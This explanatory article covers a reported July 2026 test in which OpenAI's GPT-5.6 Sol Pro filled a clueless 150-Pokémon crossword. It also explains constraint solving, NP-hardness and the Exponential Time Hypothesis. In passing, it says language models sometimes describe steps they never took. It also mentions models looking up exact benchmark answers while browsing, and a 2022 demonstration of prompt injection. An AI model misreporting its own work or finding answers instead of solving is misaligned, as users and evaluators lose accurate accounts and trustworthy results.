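# OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and the crossword with no clues (July 2026)

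## What happened in July 2026, and how well is it documented?

GPT-5.6 Sol Pro is a language model from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. According to posts on the social network X, in July 2026 it solved a crossword that had an empty grid and no clues. The answers were the names of 150 Pokémon, the creatures in the Japanese video game series. According to the same posts, the model failed on a larger grid holding all 1,025 Pokémon. The story reached a wider public on 14 July, when the consumer technology site Tom's Guide published Amanda Caswell's *OpenAI's newest model just solved a crossword with zero clues*. The rest of the headline described the result as "a huge deal for the future of AI".

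A crossword is a grid of white and black squares. Each unbroken run of white squares, across or down, is a slot, and each slot takes one answer. A square shared by an across slot and a down slot is a crossing, and both answers must have the same letter there. For example, if PIKACHU fills a seven-square across slot and a six-square down slot starts at the third square of PIKACHU, the down answer must begin with K. KABUTO, KAKUNA and KRABBY all fit, so the solver needs another crossing to choose between them.

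Ordinary crosswords also supply a clue for every slot. *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a demanding test of language understanding, wordplay, reasoning and world knowledge, with length and letter constraints. Without clues, a solver needs no wordplay and little language understanding, but still has the constraints and whatever it knows about the possible answers. In a themed grid, that knowledge can help a great deal. A solver who knows that every answer is one of 150 Pokémon has a complete word list, while an empty grid of ordinary English words leaves many thousands of candidates. "Zero clues" is accurate but makes the task sound more mysterious than it is. Puzzle magazines have long sold a very similar puzzle, the fill-in, which gives solvers a grid without clues and a list of words to put in it.

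A language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. A "reasoning model" is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This makes a large difference for a crossword, because a model that had to print the finished grid straight away couldn't try KABUTO, run into a contradiction six slots later and go back to KRABBY. The intermediate steps take time and computing, and users can often choose how much of both to allow.

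### The model and its release

OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 series on 26 June 2026 as a limited preview. According to the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Sol was the flagship, Terra was "a balanced model for everyday work", and Luna was the fast, cheap model. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with the previous generation, GPT-5.5, which suggests it meant Sol to be stronger than GPT-5.5.

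The general release came about two weeks later. On Wednesday 8 July, The Innermost Loop's daily newsletter, *Welcome to July 8, 2026* (2026), reported that the three models would ship that Thursday. The US Commerce Department had cleared the broad launch after tests by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* puts the full public release on a Friday. Either way, Sol had been on general release for less than a week when Tom's Guide referred to OpenAI's "newest model", so the phrase fits the name in the posts.

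Axios reported in *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* that Sol was open only to people on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. Users on the free plan and the $8 Go plan got Terra, but only in Codex, a programming tool, and ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks with many steps. Their ordinary chats still ran on an older model. For developers who pay by use, Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $1 and $6 for Luna.

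Paying users could also run any of the three models at different reasoning settings. Higher settings took longer and used up the user's allowance faster. Axios reported Willison's finding that the cost of the same prompt varied widely with the model and setting. So readers can't tell from the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" alone how much computing went into an answer.

In the posts, "Pro" refers to a version of the model, not to the ChatGPT Pro subscription plan. Since o1 pro mode in December 2024, OpenAI has used the label for versions that spend extra computing on each answer, and Sol Pro presumably does the same. If so, the crossword tested the model with close to the most computing per answer that OpenAI then sold. A subscriber who gave the same grid to plain Sol on a low setting could get a worse result without contradicting the posts.

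First opinions of the new models were mixed. The Innermost Loop summed up the early verdict as capable but outmatched, with the entrepreneur Matt Shumer preferring Fable, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Other testers praised Sol's persistence and described it running for a day without a goal and directing subagents, copies of a model that each take on part of a job. Such persistence is useful in a puzzle with 150 interlocking answers, but a day-long run is little evidence that the letters at the crossings will agree.

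OpenAI chose its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture as the showpiece for the launch and timed it to the model's full public release. The conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines, had been open for more than half a century. The Pokémon grid seems to have originated in one person's posts.

### The record of the test

That person appears to be Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer (someone who works on how to word requests to language models). He became known in 2022 for showing on the same network, then called Twitter, that a few hostile words in a text could make a language model ignore its instructions. He usually posts short demonstrations with one request, one result, and often a screenshot. This format works well for showing surprising results, but it isn't meant to include everything a reader would need to repeat the test.

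Three details of the crossword story depend on the posts: the version of the model, the success on 150 names and the failure on 1,025. Tom's Guide supports part of this. Its headline mentions the solved puzzle and the missing clues, and the article's URL identifies the puzzle as a 150-Pokémon crossword. The line under the headline presents a "simple" crossword as a sign that AI can handle difficult real-life problems, which is a claim about importance, not evidence that the grid was right. The image at the top is a stock photo from Unsplash, so it can't be used to check the answer.

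Nobody seems to have published a full record of the run that includes the exact prompt, the grid as the model received it, the running time, the settings and the finished answer.

The prompt matters most, because "zero clues" could describe three different tasks. If the prompt had included the 150 names, the model would have started with a word list. If it only mentioned Pokémon, the model had to recall the names and spell them correctly, which is a modest demand for a system trained on much of the web. If it gave no theme, the model had to work out from the slot lengths alone that the answers were Pokémon, which would be far more impressive. The prompt's tone may also matter. According to Scientific American, OpenAI got its proof in the cycle double cover work after telling the model not to give up.

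If the puzzle and its solution had been on the web for years, the model might have been trained on the answer or found it by searching. A grid made for the occasion would rule that out.

Running time is only a rough guide to how much work the model did, because the same reasoning takes longer on slower hardware. OpenAI planned to offer Sol on Cerebras chips at 750 tokens per second. At that speed, an hour of output would come to 2.7 million tokens and cost $81 at Sol's list price. Slower hardware would produce far fewer tokens in an hour. Running time also doesn't show whether the model reasoned through the grid in words or wrote a program to search it.

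The best reason to take the posts seriously is that a false claim would have been easy to expose. Given the empty grid and the model's solution, a short program could instantly confirm that every entry is a Pokémon from the list, that no name appears twice, that each name fills its slot exactly, and that the letters agree at every crossing. Checking 150 names by hand would be tedious. Still, no independent check of the finished grid has been found, and a reader could easily miss two wrong names in the corner of a screenshot.

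The posts are also more credible because they report a failure, on the 1,025-name grid. People tend to share demonstrations that worked, and readers on X rarely learn how many attempts came before. Someone intent only on making the model look good would have left the failure out. On balance, it is reasonable to believe that Sol Pro filled the smaller grid at least once. That doesn't establish how often it would succeed again, because language models choose their words partly at random, and the same prompt can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

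*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) addresses that question with a systematic test. It gave 51 models from 11 providers a set of 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds. The puzzles came from a collection of 62,231, each with a single verified solution, and software checked the work step by step. Every model was tested under two known conditions. In one it had to answer in a single reply, and in the other it could work over many turns and have its progress checked along the way. This design lets a reader tell a lucky run from a dependable skill and see how much the checking helped. The Pokémon test has two grids of very different sizes and one reported result on each.

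The original run has since become harder to repeat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) records that Plus and Pro subscribers got an updated Sol in ChatGPT on 6 August, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI now distinguishes the two versions by month. Anyone who typed the same request into ChatGPT after that date may have been testing a different model, so a success or failure there would be weak evidence about the original run. OpenAI released a new generation in September 2026, starting with GPT-6 Astra and followed later that month by the smaller models described in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*.

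## How can a crossword be solved without clues?

The number of slots in an empty grid, their lengths and where they cross all limit which words can go in. With a complete word list in which each word is used once, the puzzle is a fill-in, which people can solve by comparing letters, even in a language they don't speak.

*Filling Crosswords is Very Hard* (Gourvès, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar puzzle from a French television magazine. Its grid takes up to 14 words, and the magazine prints neither clues nor a word list. The solver can use any valid French words, but some letters carry points and the filled grid has to reach a target score, 330 in one example. A Pokémon grid with only its theme given is similar, except that the possible answers form a short, definite list.

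"150 Pokémon" most naturally means the first 150 in the series' own numbering, from BULBASAUR to MEWTWO. Crosswords normally leave out spaces and punctuation, so MR. MIME becomes MRMIME and FARFETCH'D becomes FARFETCHD. Two Pokémon share the name NIDORAN and are told apart only by a male or female symbol, so without the symbols NIDORAN goes into the grid twice.

Computer scientists would call this puzzle a constraint satisfaction problem, meaning a problem of choosing a value for each of several variables so that every stated rule holds. The variables here are the slots, $S_1$ to $S_{150}$, and the value of a slot is the name that goes in it. Each slot has a candidate set, the names that can still go there. At the start, that set contains every name of the right length. A solution then has to obey two rules:

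- **The crossing rule.** If square $a$ of slot $S_i$ is also square $b$ of slot $S_j$, then letter $a$ of the name in $S_i$ must equal letter $b$ of the name in $S_j$.
- **The all-different rule.** No two slots may take the same entry from the list. (The two NIDORANs count as separate entries.)

Since there are as many slots as names, the all-different rule also means every name must appear somewhere. So if ABRA can go in only one slot, it must go there, even if other names would fit that slot too.

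A programmer could instead treat each white square as a variable and choose its letter. *Generating News-Centric Crossword Puzzles As A Constraint Satisfaction and Optimization Problem* (2023) describes both approaches in programs that build crosswords, a task very close to solving a fill-in. Mazlack and colleagues filled grids letter by letter in 1976, and Ginsberg and colleagues worked word by word in 1990. Meehan and colleagues later compared the two and found word by word more effective. Working word by word also suits a closed list like this one, because choosing a name fixes several squares at once and can't produce a string of letters that isn't a Pokémon.

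### What the lengths settle

There are 150! ways to put 150 names into 150 slots, or about 5.7 × 10^262. Almost all of them put some name into a slot of the wrong size. If each name goes only into slots of its own length, the count falls to the product of the arrangements at each length:

| Letters | Names | Ways to arrange them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.6 million |
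| 6 | 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 |
| 7 | 43 | 6.0 × 10^52 |
| 8 | 26 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| 9 | 23 | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| 10 | 13 | 6.2 billion |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives about 9.1 × 10^151 arrangements, or half that if swapping the two NIDORANs doesn't count as a change. So the lengths alone cut the search by a factor of roughly 10^111. There are still far too many arrangements for blind trial and error. A computer testing a trillion every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^30.

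The same table lets a solver test a guess about the theme. An empty grid with one three-letter slot, four four-letter slots, ten five-letter slots and so on matches the list exactly. If the grid had two three-letter slots, these 150 names couldn't fill it.

### A worked example

MUK is the only three-letter name among the first 150 Pokémon, so it must go in the three-letter slot. (Including number 151, MEW, would add a second candidate.) If the K of MUK is also the second letter of a five-letter slot, the candidates for that slot are ARBOK, DITTO, DODUO, EEVEE, EKANS, GLOOM, GOLEM, HYPNO, PARAS and ZUBAT, and only EKANS has K as its second letter.

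Suppose that the final S of EKANS starts a four-letter slot. The four-letter names are ABRA, JYNX, ONIX and SEEL, so the answer is SEEL. If the third letter of SEEL starts another five-letter slot, the solver needs a five-letter name beginning with E. The list has EEVEE and EKANS, but EKANS is already in the grid, so the answer must be EEVEE.

```
. . E . . .
M U K . . .
. . A . . .
. . N . . .
. . S E E L
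. . . . E .
. . . . V .
. . . . E .
. . . . E .
```

The first three of these four answers follow from length and letters alone, and the last also needs the rule that all answers must be different. Placing MUK, EKANS, SEEL and EEVEE reduces the number of length-sorted arrangements by a factor of only 360. The chain helps mainly by filling 14 squares, because every other slot that passes through one of them has lost most of its candidates.

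Some crossings leave a tie. If the X of VULPIX is the last letter of a four-letter slot, both ONIX and JYNX fit. Another crossing may decide between them. For example, if a six-letter slot runs through the first square of the tied slot, the answer has to be ONIX. JYNX would put a J in that square, and the only other names on the list with a J, JOLTEON and JIGGLYPUFF, are too long for the six-letter slot.

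The all-different rule can also break the tie, and it applies across the whole grid. If the solver finds that ONIX belongs in the opposite corner, JYNX goes in this slot.

### Propagation and backtracking

Propagation means removing a name from a slot's candidate set when it conflicts with a crossing slot or has already been used. It can make progress before any answer is certain. In the earlier example, the six-letter slot under the K of PIKACHU could hold KABUTO, KAKUNA or KRABBY. If its last square also starts a four-letter slot, KRABBY is impossible, because the four-letter names start only with A, J, O or S. The remaining candidates end in O and A, so the four-letter slot must hold ONIX or ABRA.

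Suppose next that the last square of that four-letter slot starts an eight-letter slot. No Pokémon on the list starts with X, so ONIX drops out. ONIX was the only four-letter name that could start with the O of KABUTO, so KABUTO drops out too. That leaves KAKUNA and ABRA, and the eight-letter slot must be ALAKAZAM, ARCANINE or ARTICUNO. Without guessing, the solver has filled two slots and cut the candidates for a third from 26 to three.

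Propagation doesn't always solve the puzzle, because it usually compares only two slots at a time. For example, a partly filled grid might have three four-letter slots that all end in X, each of which can take ONIX or JYNX. Any two of these slots are compatible, since one can take ONIX and the other JYNX. But two names can't fill three slots without a repeat, and a program that checks only pairs won't detect the conflict.

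At this point the solver guesses, putting ONIX in one of the slots. The other two must now both be JYNX, which breaks the all-different rule, so the solver removes ONIX and tries JYNX instead. That fails in the same way, which means some earlier guess was wrong, so the solver goes back to that guess. This process of making guesses and undoing those that lead to a contradiction is called backtracking.

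A complete solver for this puzzle is short. It starts by giving every slot all the names of its length, then runs the following:

```
solve(candidates):
    repeat until nothing changes:
        for each crossing between slots A and B:
            remove from A each name that agrees with no name left in B
            remove from B each name that agrees with no name left in A
        for each slot with exactly one name left:
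            remove that name from every other slot
    if any slot has no names left:
        return "no solution"
    if every slot has exactly one name left:
        return the finished grid
    choose the unsettled slot with the fewest names left
    for each name in that slot:
        try solve() on a copy in which the slot holds only this name
        if that gives a finished grid, return it
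    return "no solution"
```

Whenever the program guesses, it works on a copy of the candidate sets, so it can undo a bad guess by discarding the copy. Choosing the slot with the fewest names keeps the number of guesses small. One wrong guess in a slot with two candidates leaves only the right one, while a slot with 20 could take 19 wrong guesses.

This method works well on the Pokémon list because a few letters rule out most names. The most common length is seven letters, with 43 names. A solver who learns the first letter of a seven-letter answer has fewer than four candidates left on average. The worst first letters, P and S, leave six each, and seven others (C, F, H, I, J, T and W) leave one each. A second letter usually identifies the name. For example, six of the seven-letter names start with P and six have L as their third letter, but only POLIWAG has both.

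### When does a grid have exactly one solution?

Once a solver has found a valid fill, any other solution must move some names to different slots of the same length. The solution is unique if no such rearrangement satisfies all the crossings. The simplest rearrangement is a swap. Suppose VULPIX and SNORLAX each supply the final X of a four-letter slot, and those two slots have no other crossings. If ONIX and JYNX fill those slots, they can trade places, so the grid has at least two solutions. Neither propagation nor more computing can determine which solution is the intended one, because the grid doesn't contain that information.

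Such swaps are more likely with Pokémon names than with ordinary words, because a creature often shares part of its name with the form it evolves into. NIDORINA and NIDORINO differ only in their last letter, so a solver can exchange them unless another word crosses the last square of at least one of them. JIGGLYPUFF and WIGGLYTUFF differ only in their first and seventh letters. GOLDUCK and GOLDEEN aren't related in the games, but they share their first four letters, so a grid that crosses both names only within those letters also has a second solution. Three or more names can cause the same problem by rotating among their slots.

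A rough calculation suggests how many crossings a grid needs. The 150 names contain 1,095 letters. A and E appear 116 times each, while J appears only three times. Two letters drawn at random from this pool match about 6% of the time. If every crossing were an independent test with those odds, 125 crossings would bring the expected number of accidental solutions below one. A connected grid of 150 slots has more than that, at least 149, because each slot after the first must cross an earlier one.

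A connected Pokémon grid usually has enough crossings overall, but individual slots can have too few. With only 149 crossings, the grid averages just under two per slot, and some slots have only one. The names in those slots are the easiest to swap. Three or four crossings per slot, placed where similar names differ, would make a unique solution much more likely.

Symmetry can also allow a second solution. If the pattern of black and white squares is symmetrical across the diagonal from top left to bottom right, reflecting a finished grid across that diagonal swaps the across and down answers and gives another valid fill. The half-turn symmetry of most newspaper crosswords doesn't cause this, because turning the grid upside down makes the answers run backwards.

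A grid maker can check for all of these problems with the same program that solves the puzzle. After finding one finished grid, the program undoes its last guess and keeps searching. If it runs out of guesses without finding another, the solution is unique. Nobody seems to have reported such a check on the July grid. If that grid had several solutions, the model could have solved it correctly with a different fill from the maker's.

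### How hard can filling a grid get?

Michael Garey and David Johnson included crossword filling as problem GP14 in *Computers and Intractability*, their 1979 catalogue of computationally hard problems. The problem is to decide whether the words on a given list can completely fill a given grid. Gourvès and colleagues report that the proof of its difficulty came from a personal communication with Lewis and Papadimitriou.

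That question is NP-complete. Anyone can check a finished grid quickly, but no known method can always quickly find one or show that none exists. "Quickly" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size. A quick method for crosswords would give quick methods for every other problem whose answers can be checked quickly. Any problem for which a quick method would do this is called NP-hard, even if its own answers can't be checked quickly.

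Gourvès and colleagues studied which feature of a crossword makes it hard to solve. They represented the crossword as a graph, with a point for each slot and a line for each crossing. Many hard problems become manageable when the graph resembles a tree, whose branches never rejoin. This is also true of crosswords if words can repeat. The time needed is then roughly $m^{tw}$, where $m$ is the number of words and $tw$, the treewidth, measures how far the graph is from being a tree.

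If words can't repeat, a simple grid no longer helps. The paper proves that the problem stays NP-hard even when the alphabet has only three letters and the grid consists of separate T shapes, each with one across slot and one down slot that meet in a single square. If words could repeat, a solver could fill each T separately. Because they can't, a word used in one T is unavailable to the others, so a choice in one can make another impossible to fill. The all-different rule helped to pick EEVEE over EKANS in the Pokémon example, but in the worst case it makes the puzzle hard.

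The proof for a slightly different grid shows how a word list can encode another problem. In the 3-Partition problem, the task is to split $3n$ different whole numbers into $n$ groups of three with equal sums. The proof turns this into a crossword with an alphabet of two letters, here called "marker" and "filler". For every group of three numbers with the right sum, the list contains a long word with markers in the three positions that stand for those numbers.

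The words in the grid's $n$ long across slots determine the groups. Each long slot has $3n$ down slots hanging from it, one for each number, and each down slot's length equals its number. Extra across slots with no crossings hold the unused long words. For each number, the list has $n$ words of that length, and only one starts with a marker. The grid has exactly $n$ slots of that length, so all $n$ words must be used. Each number's marker appears under exactly one long word, so each number belongs to exactly one group. Filling the grid therefore solves the partition problem.

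### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some of the paper's other results use the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), but none of these NP-hardness proofs do. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of setting each of $n$ variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition mentions at most three variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ time for some fixed $c > 0$. Researchers assumed this to show that other problems must take a long time too.

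The obvious method is to try every way of filling the across slots, which takes at most about $m^k$ attempts for $m$ words and $k$ across slots. Each attempt fixes every crossing square, and Gourvès and colleagues show that assigning the remaining words to the remaining slots is then a standard matching problem, which can be solved quickly. Assuming ETH, they proved that no algorithm could do much better, because the exponent in the running time had to grow in step with $k$. Under a version of ETH that also covers algorithms using random choices, they proved that the exponent had to grow with the square of the total number of slots, even with a two-letter alphabet.

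In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ETH is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the new algorithm as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

where $m$ is now the number of conditions. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to break the hypothesis. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published its own refutation, which an internal research version of its Claude model discovered. The two companies also produced versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. They credited the main ideas to themselves and said that they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore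 constructions and formalize arguments.

The NP-hardness results still hold, including the one about separate T shapes, but the two time limits have lost their premise. OpenAI's algorithm needs no random choices, so it counts against both the original ETH and the version that allows random choices. As Computational Complexity points out, the failure of ETH doesn't make the results derived from it false. A much faster way to fill crosswords may or may not exist, but this argument can no longer rule it out.

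The new algorithm also doesn't automatically speed up crosswords. Computational Complexity explains that it applies to 3-SAT and closely related problems, and that translating other problems into that form can create far too many variables. For the Pokémon grid, a natural translation has one true-or-false variable for each pairing of a slot with a name that fits it, such as "this slot holds ONIX". That makes 4,240 variables, or $2^{4240}$ combinations. Sorting the names by length had already reduced the puzzle to about $2^{504}$ arrangements, so an algorithm would have to divide the exponent by more than eight just to match that.

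In practice OpenAI's algorithm wouldn't shrink the exponent at all. Szeider, at TU Wien in Vienna, worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* how large a problem has to be before the algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every possibility. For the faster of the two versions in OpenAI's paper, the problem would need at least $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store.

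### Why a themed grid is usually easier

Worst-case results cover all possible grids and word lists as they grow, including puzzles nobody would print. A grid of 150 Pokémon is a single puzzle of fixed size, so NP-hardness can't be used to predict how long a program will take to solve it.

The lists in the hardness proofs are also very different from a list of Pokémon. With a two-letter alphabet, two random letters match about half the time, so a wrong word often fits at a crossing. A wrong Pokémon name fits at about one crossing in 16. By that rough figure, in a seven-letter slot with one correct answer and 42 wrong ones, one known letter leaves two or three wrong names, and two known letters leave about 0.15 on average. Most mistakes therefore show up within a few crossings, before the solver has placed many other names that depend on them.

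Neither the theoretical guarantees nor the NP-hardness proofs are a good guide to how hard the Pokémon grid is. Gourvès and colleagues give a method that tries every letter in every crossing square, and they allow for as many as $n^2/4$ crossings among $n$ slots. For 150 slots and 26 letters, this comes to about 10^7,959 combinations, far more than the 150! blind assignments. The method makes more sense for small grids with large dictionaries, which Gourvès and colleagues had in mind.

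Constraint problems are often hardest when they have a moderate number of constraints. In a crossword with very few crossings, almost any fill works, while many crossings make wrong guesses fail at once. Between these extremes, a solver can fill much of the grid before discovering that an early choice was wrong. A themed grid can fall into this range if its maker is careless or malicious. Crossing the seven-letter names mainly at A, E and O would leave many candidates for each slot, and connecting MUK to the rest only through its U would waste the best starting point. A longer list has a similar effect because it includes more names of each length.

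A program like the one above should solve an ordinary connected grid of the first 150 names, with several crossings per slot, in seconds at most and with few guesses. A person could solve it by hand in an afternoon or two, using a printed list of the names.

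## What did the model have to do, and did it write a program?

A program that solves fill-ins is given the slots, the squares where they cross, and a correctly spelled list of names. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had to work these out from whatever its user sent. It then had to find an arrangement that fits and put each letter in the right square. It could have searched for the arrangement by reasoning in words or by writing and running a program. No public record of the run seems to show which method it used.

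### Reading the grid

The 150 names have 1,095 letters, and connecting them in one grid takes at least 149 shared squares, so the grid has at most 946 white squares. If about half the squares are black, the grid is a little over 40 squares on each side. Most American newspapers print a 15-by-15 daily crossword.

If the user sent a picture, the model had to work out the slots by deciding whether each of nearly 2,000 squares was black or white and keeping count of the rows and columns.

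Mistaking one black square for a white one can join two slots. If MUK and SEEL are in the same row with one black square between them, misreading that square would turn them into a single eight-letter slot, where the model might try ALAKAZAM. Counting the slots by length would reveal the mistake, because the grid's only three-letter slot would be missing.

Miscounting a column is harder to catch, because every slot can keep its correct length. Suppose a six-letter down slot starts at the K of PIKACHU, but the model places it one square too far right, at the A. No six-letter name on the list starts with A, so the model would reach a contradiction and probably reject PIKACHU, even though it is correct.

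In April 2025, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) presented the two models as OpenAI's first to use images within their chain of thought. They could zoom in on a picture, rotate it or transform it in other ways as they worked. OpenAI's examples were photos of whiteboards, textbook diagrams and hand-drawn sketches, including blurry and reversed ones. Zooming should help with a grid 40 squares wide because the model can read one part at a time, but it then has to join the parts without repeating or dropping a row.

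The same models could also analyze uploaded files with Python, a programming language. A short Python program can measure the brightness at the center of each square and print the grid as ones and zeros. For a clean, computer-drawn image, this is more reliable than using the model's vision.

The user could also have typed the grid as text, with one symbol for black squares and another for white. The model then doesn't have to see the squares, but it still has to count them. One token can cover several identical symbols in a row, so a model can easily lose its place in a line of 40.

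### Was the model told the theme?

How Sol Pro learned the theme is also unknown. If it had worked out the theme from an empty grid, Tom's Guide would probably have said so in its headline. It seems more likely that the user named the theme, supplied the list, or gave the theme away by accident, for example with an image file called "pokemon-crossword".

Without the theme, the puzzle is far harder. An American Scrabble dictionary has more than 20,000 seven-letter words, compared with 43 names of that length on the Pokémon list. With a dictionary like that, there are roughly $10^{640}$ ways to assign a word of the right length to each of the 150 slots.

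Suppose the grid has 300 crossings, or four per slot on average, and two random letters match about one time in 16. The crossings then cut the number of fills by a factor of $16^{300}$, or about $10^{361}$, which still leaves something like $10^{280}$ valid fills. Finding any one of them would take skill, but it would almost certainly not be the one the maker intended. To find that one, the solver has to guess the theme.

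The slot lengths would confirm a guess of "Pokémon" almost beyond doubt. If you drew 150 words at random from a source with the same mix of lengths as the Pokémon list, they would match the list's count at every length only about once in a million tries. The hard part is thinking of Pokémon in the first place, but the number of slots helps, because few well-known lists have exactly 150 entries.

### Getting the names right

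A model that recalls the names from its training may also recall common misspellings, some of which change a name's length. GYARADOS is often spelled without its first A, which would leave the solver with 44 names for 43 seven-letter slots. VICTREEBEL ends in a single L, although BELLSPROUT and WEEPINBELL, the two Pokémon that evolve into it, both contain a double L. With an extra L, it would have 11 letters and fit no slot.

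NINETALES is more troublesome because people often misspell it as NINETAILS, which also has nine letters, so counting letters won't reveal the mistake. The two spellings differ only in the seventh and eighth letters, so the solver will hit a contradiction only if another name crosses one of those squares. Otherwise, the finished grid can contain a misspelled Pokémon and still be right at every crossing.

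Names with punctuation also force the solver to guess what the grid maker did. The earlier count of names by length left out punctuation and used NIDORAN twice. Other choices are reasonable, and each leaves a trace in the slot lengths:

| Grid maker's choice | Slots under the usual convention | Slots under this choice |
|---|---|---|
| MR. MIME keeps its period, in a square of its own | 30 of six letters, 43 of seven | 29 of six, 44 of seven |
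| FARFETCH'D keeps its apostrophe | 23 of nine, 13 of ten | 22 of nine, 14 of ten |
| The two Nidorans become NIDORANF and NIDORANM | 43 of seven, 26 of eight | 41 of seven, 28 of eight |
| NIDORAN appears once, and MEW makes up the number | 1 of three, 43 of seven | 2 of three, 42 of seven |

The last choice would appeal to a maker who wanted 150 different answers. A solver whose list almost fits the grid should try these variations before deciding that the puzzle is impossible or the theme is wrong. If the user supplied the exact list, the model didn't have to work any of this out.

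### Searching in words

To search in words, the model has to propagate constraints and backtrack in its chain of reasoning, writing out each deduction.

This is harder for a language model than it looks. The model receives CHARMANDER as a few tokens, not ten letters, so it has to spell out the name before it can identify the sixth letter as A. It also has to keep track of what it has filled in and which placements depended on a guess that failed. A program can discard a failed guess completely, but the model's earlier text remains, including the mistakes.

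A model that is nearly always right about single crossings can still fail on a large grid. If it compares letters correctly 99% of the time and makes one comparison at each of 300 crossings, it has about a 5% chance of finishing without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance rises to 74%. The model can also recheck its work, and a contradiction often reveals an earlier mistake, so these figures are too pessimistic for a model that does.

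The amount of text needed isn't prohibitive. If the model visited each of the 150 slots ten times and wrote 100 tokens each time, it would produce 150,000 tokens, which would cost $4.50 at Sol's list price for output.

### Searching in code

The model could instead write a solver like the one described earlier, give it the grid and the names, and run it. The search would then be exact. Most of the remaining risk would be in the input, since the program would still try to fit NINETAILS into a misread grid.

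The program would usually report that no solution exists, which means the grid, the list or the code must contain a mistake. A model that gets stuck while reasoning in words can't easily determine whether it started from bad information or missed a possibility.

The model could also combine the two methods, for example by reasoning through most of the grid and using code only to look up names that fit a pattern or to check the final answer. A finished grid doesn't show which approach the model used.

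### What tools and "Pro" add

By July 2026, OpenAI's models had been able to choose between reasoning and tools for more than a year. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach o3 and o4-mini when and how to use tools. In ChatGPT, they could search the web, run Python, and examine and generate images. They could also use several tools in a row. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model looks up public data on energy use, writes code for a forecast, and graphs the result.

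Sol Pro probably had at least as many tools in ChatGPT as o3 had 15 months earlier. Axios reported that the new desktop app released with GPT-5.6 combined ordinary chat, the programming tool Codex and the ChatGPT Work agent. A subscriber could therefore have given the crossword to an OpenAI model in a setting built for writing and running code.

Developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API) can choose which tools to provide. Without any, the model would have to search in words. The web address of the Tom's Guide article credits "ChatGPT", but this is weak evidence that the run took place in the app, because journalists often use that name for any OpenAI model.

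OpenAI described o3-pro in June 2025 as a version of o3 "designed to think longer" and give the most reliable responses, and had said it would come with full tool support. OpenAI also reported that o3's performance kept improving the longer it was allowed to think. If Sol Pro follows the same pattern, the extra time would help most with a search in words, where the model could try more guesses and recheck more crossings. A solver program that finishes in a second would benefit little from the extra time, although the model could use it to check that it had read the grid correctly.

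Web search raises a separate problem, because the model might find the answer instead of working it out. OpenAI faced this when it tested its models with browsing on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. It blocked some websites and used another reasoning model to look for suspicious behavior. OpenAI counted it as suspicious if a model found a page whose main purpose was to give the exact answer, but not if it consulted a reference work that a diligent person might use. By that standard, Sol Pro could fairly look up a list of Pokémon but not a picture of the completed grid.

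### Did it write a program?

According to others' reports, the posts give the model's name and the two results but not the method. A full log of the run, including any code, would show whether the model wrote a program. A screenshot of the finished grid wouldn't be enough, and the model's own later account would be unreliable because language models sometimes describe steps they never took. Anyone who still has access to the July model could also send it the same grid through the API with every tool switched off, to test whether it can fill the grid without running code.

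If Sol Pro had Python available, it probably wrote a program. OpenAI trains its models to use tools where they help, and code would obviously help in a search with 150 interlocking names. But this is a guess about a typical run, and the user may have told the model to work without code.

If the model wrote a program, it recognized an unusual puzzle as a standard search problem, turned the grid into data, and produced working code without being told how. That is useful, and someone who only wants the grid filled has no reason to care how the model did it. But an ordinary computer would have done the searching, using methods programmers have known for decades.

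A solution found entirely in words would be a more impressive feat of reasoning, because the model would have had to keep hundreds of letter constraints consistent through a very long text and undo its own mistakes. That ability matters for problems that are hard to turn into a program, such as planning a project whose rules are vague or still changing.

OpenAI made a similar distinction in its own test results. With Python available, o3 scored 98.4% and o4-mini 99.5% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. OpenAI said that access to a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier, so these scores shouldn't be compared with those of models working without tools. Crossword results obtained with and without tools call for the same caution.

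### Writing in the letters

The model can assign every name to the correct slot and still make mistakes when it writes out the grid. If it prints the grid as text, one missing character shifts the rest of that row to the left and breaks every down answer that crosses the shifted part. If it generates a picture, it may draw some letters badly or put them in the wrong squares. A program avoids both problems by filling the squares directly from the solution.

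A reader can also spot mistakes more easily in a filled grid than in a list of answers. If the model wrongly makes the K of KABUTO share a square with the A of PIKACHU, both names still look fine in a list. In a filled grid, that square can hold only one letter, so the reader would see either PIKKCHU or AABUTO.

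## Why did a grid of 1,025 names defeat it?

After the 150-name puzzle, Riley Goodside gave GPT-5.6 Sol Pro a grid for the names of all 1,025 Pokémon. The model reportedly didn't finish in time. Nobody seems to have published the grid, the time limit, or how far the model got.

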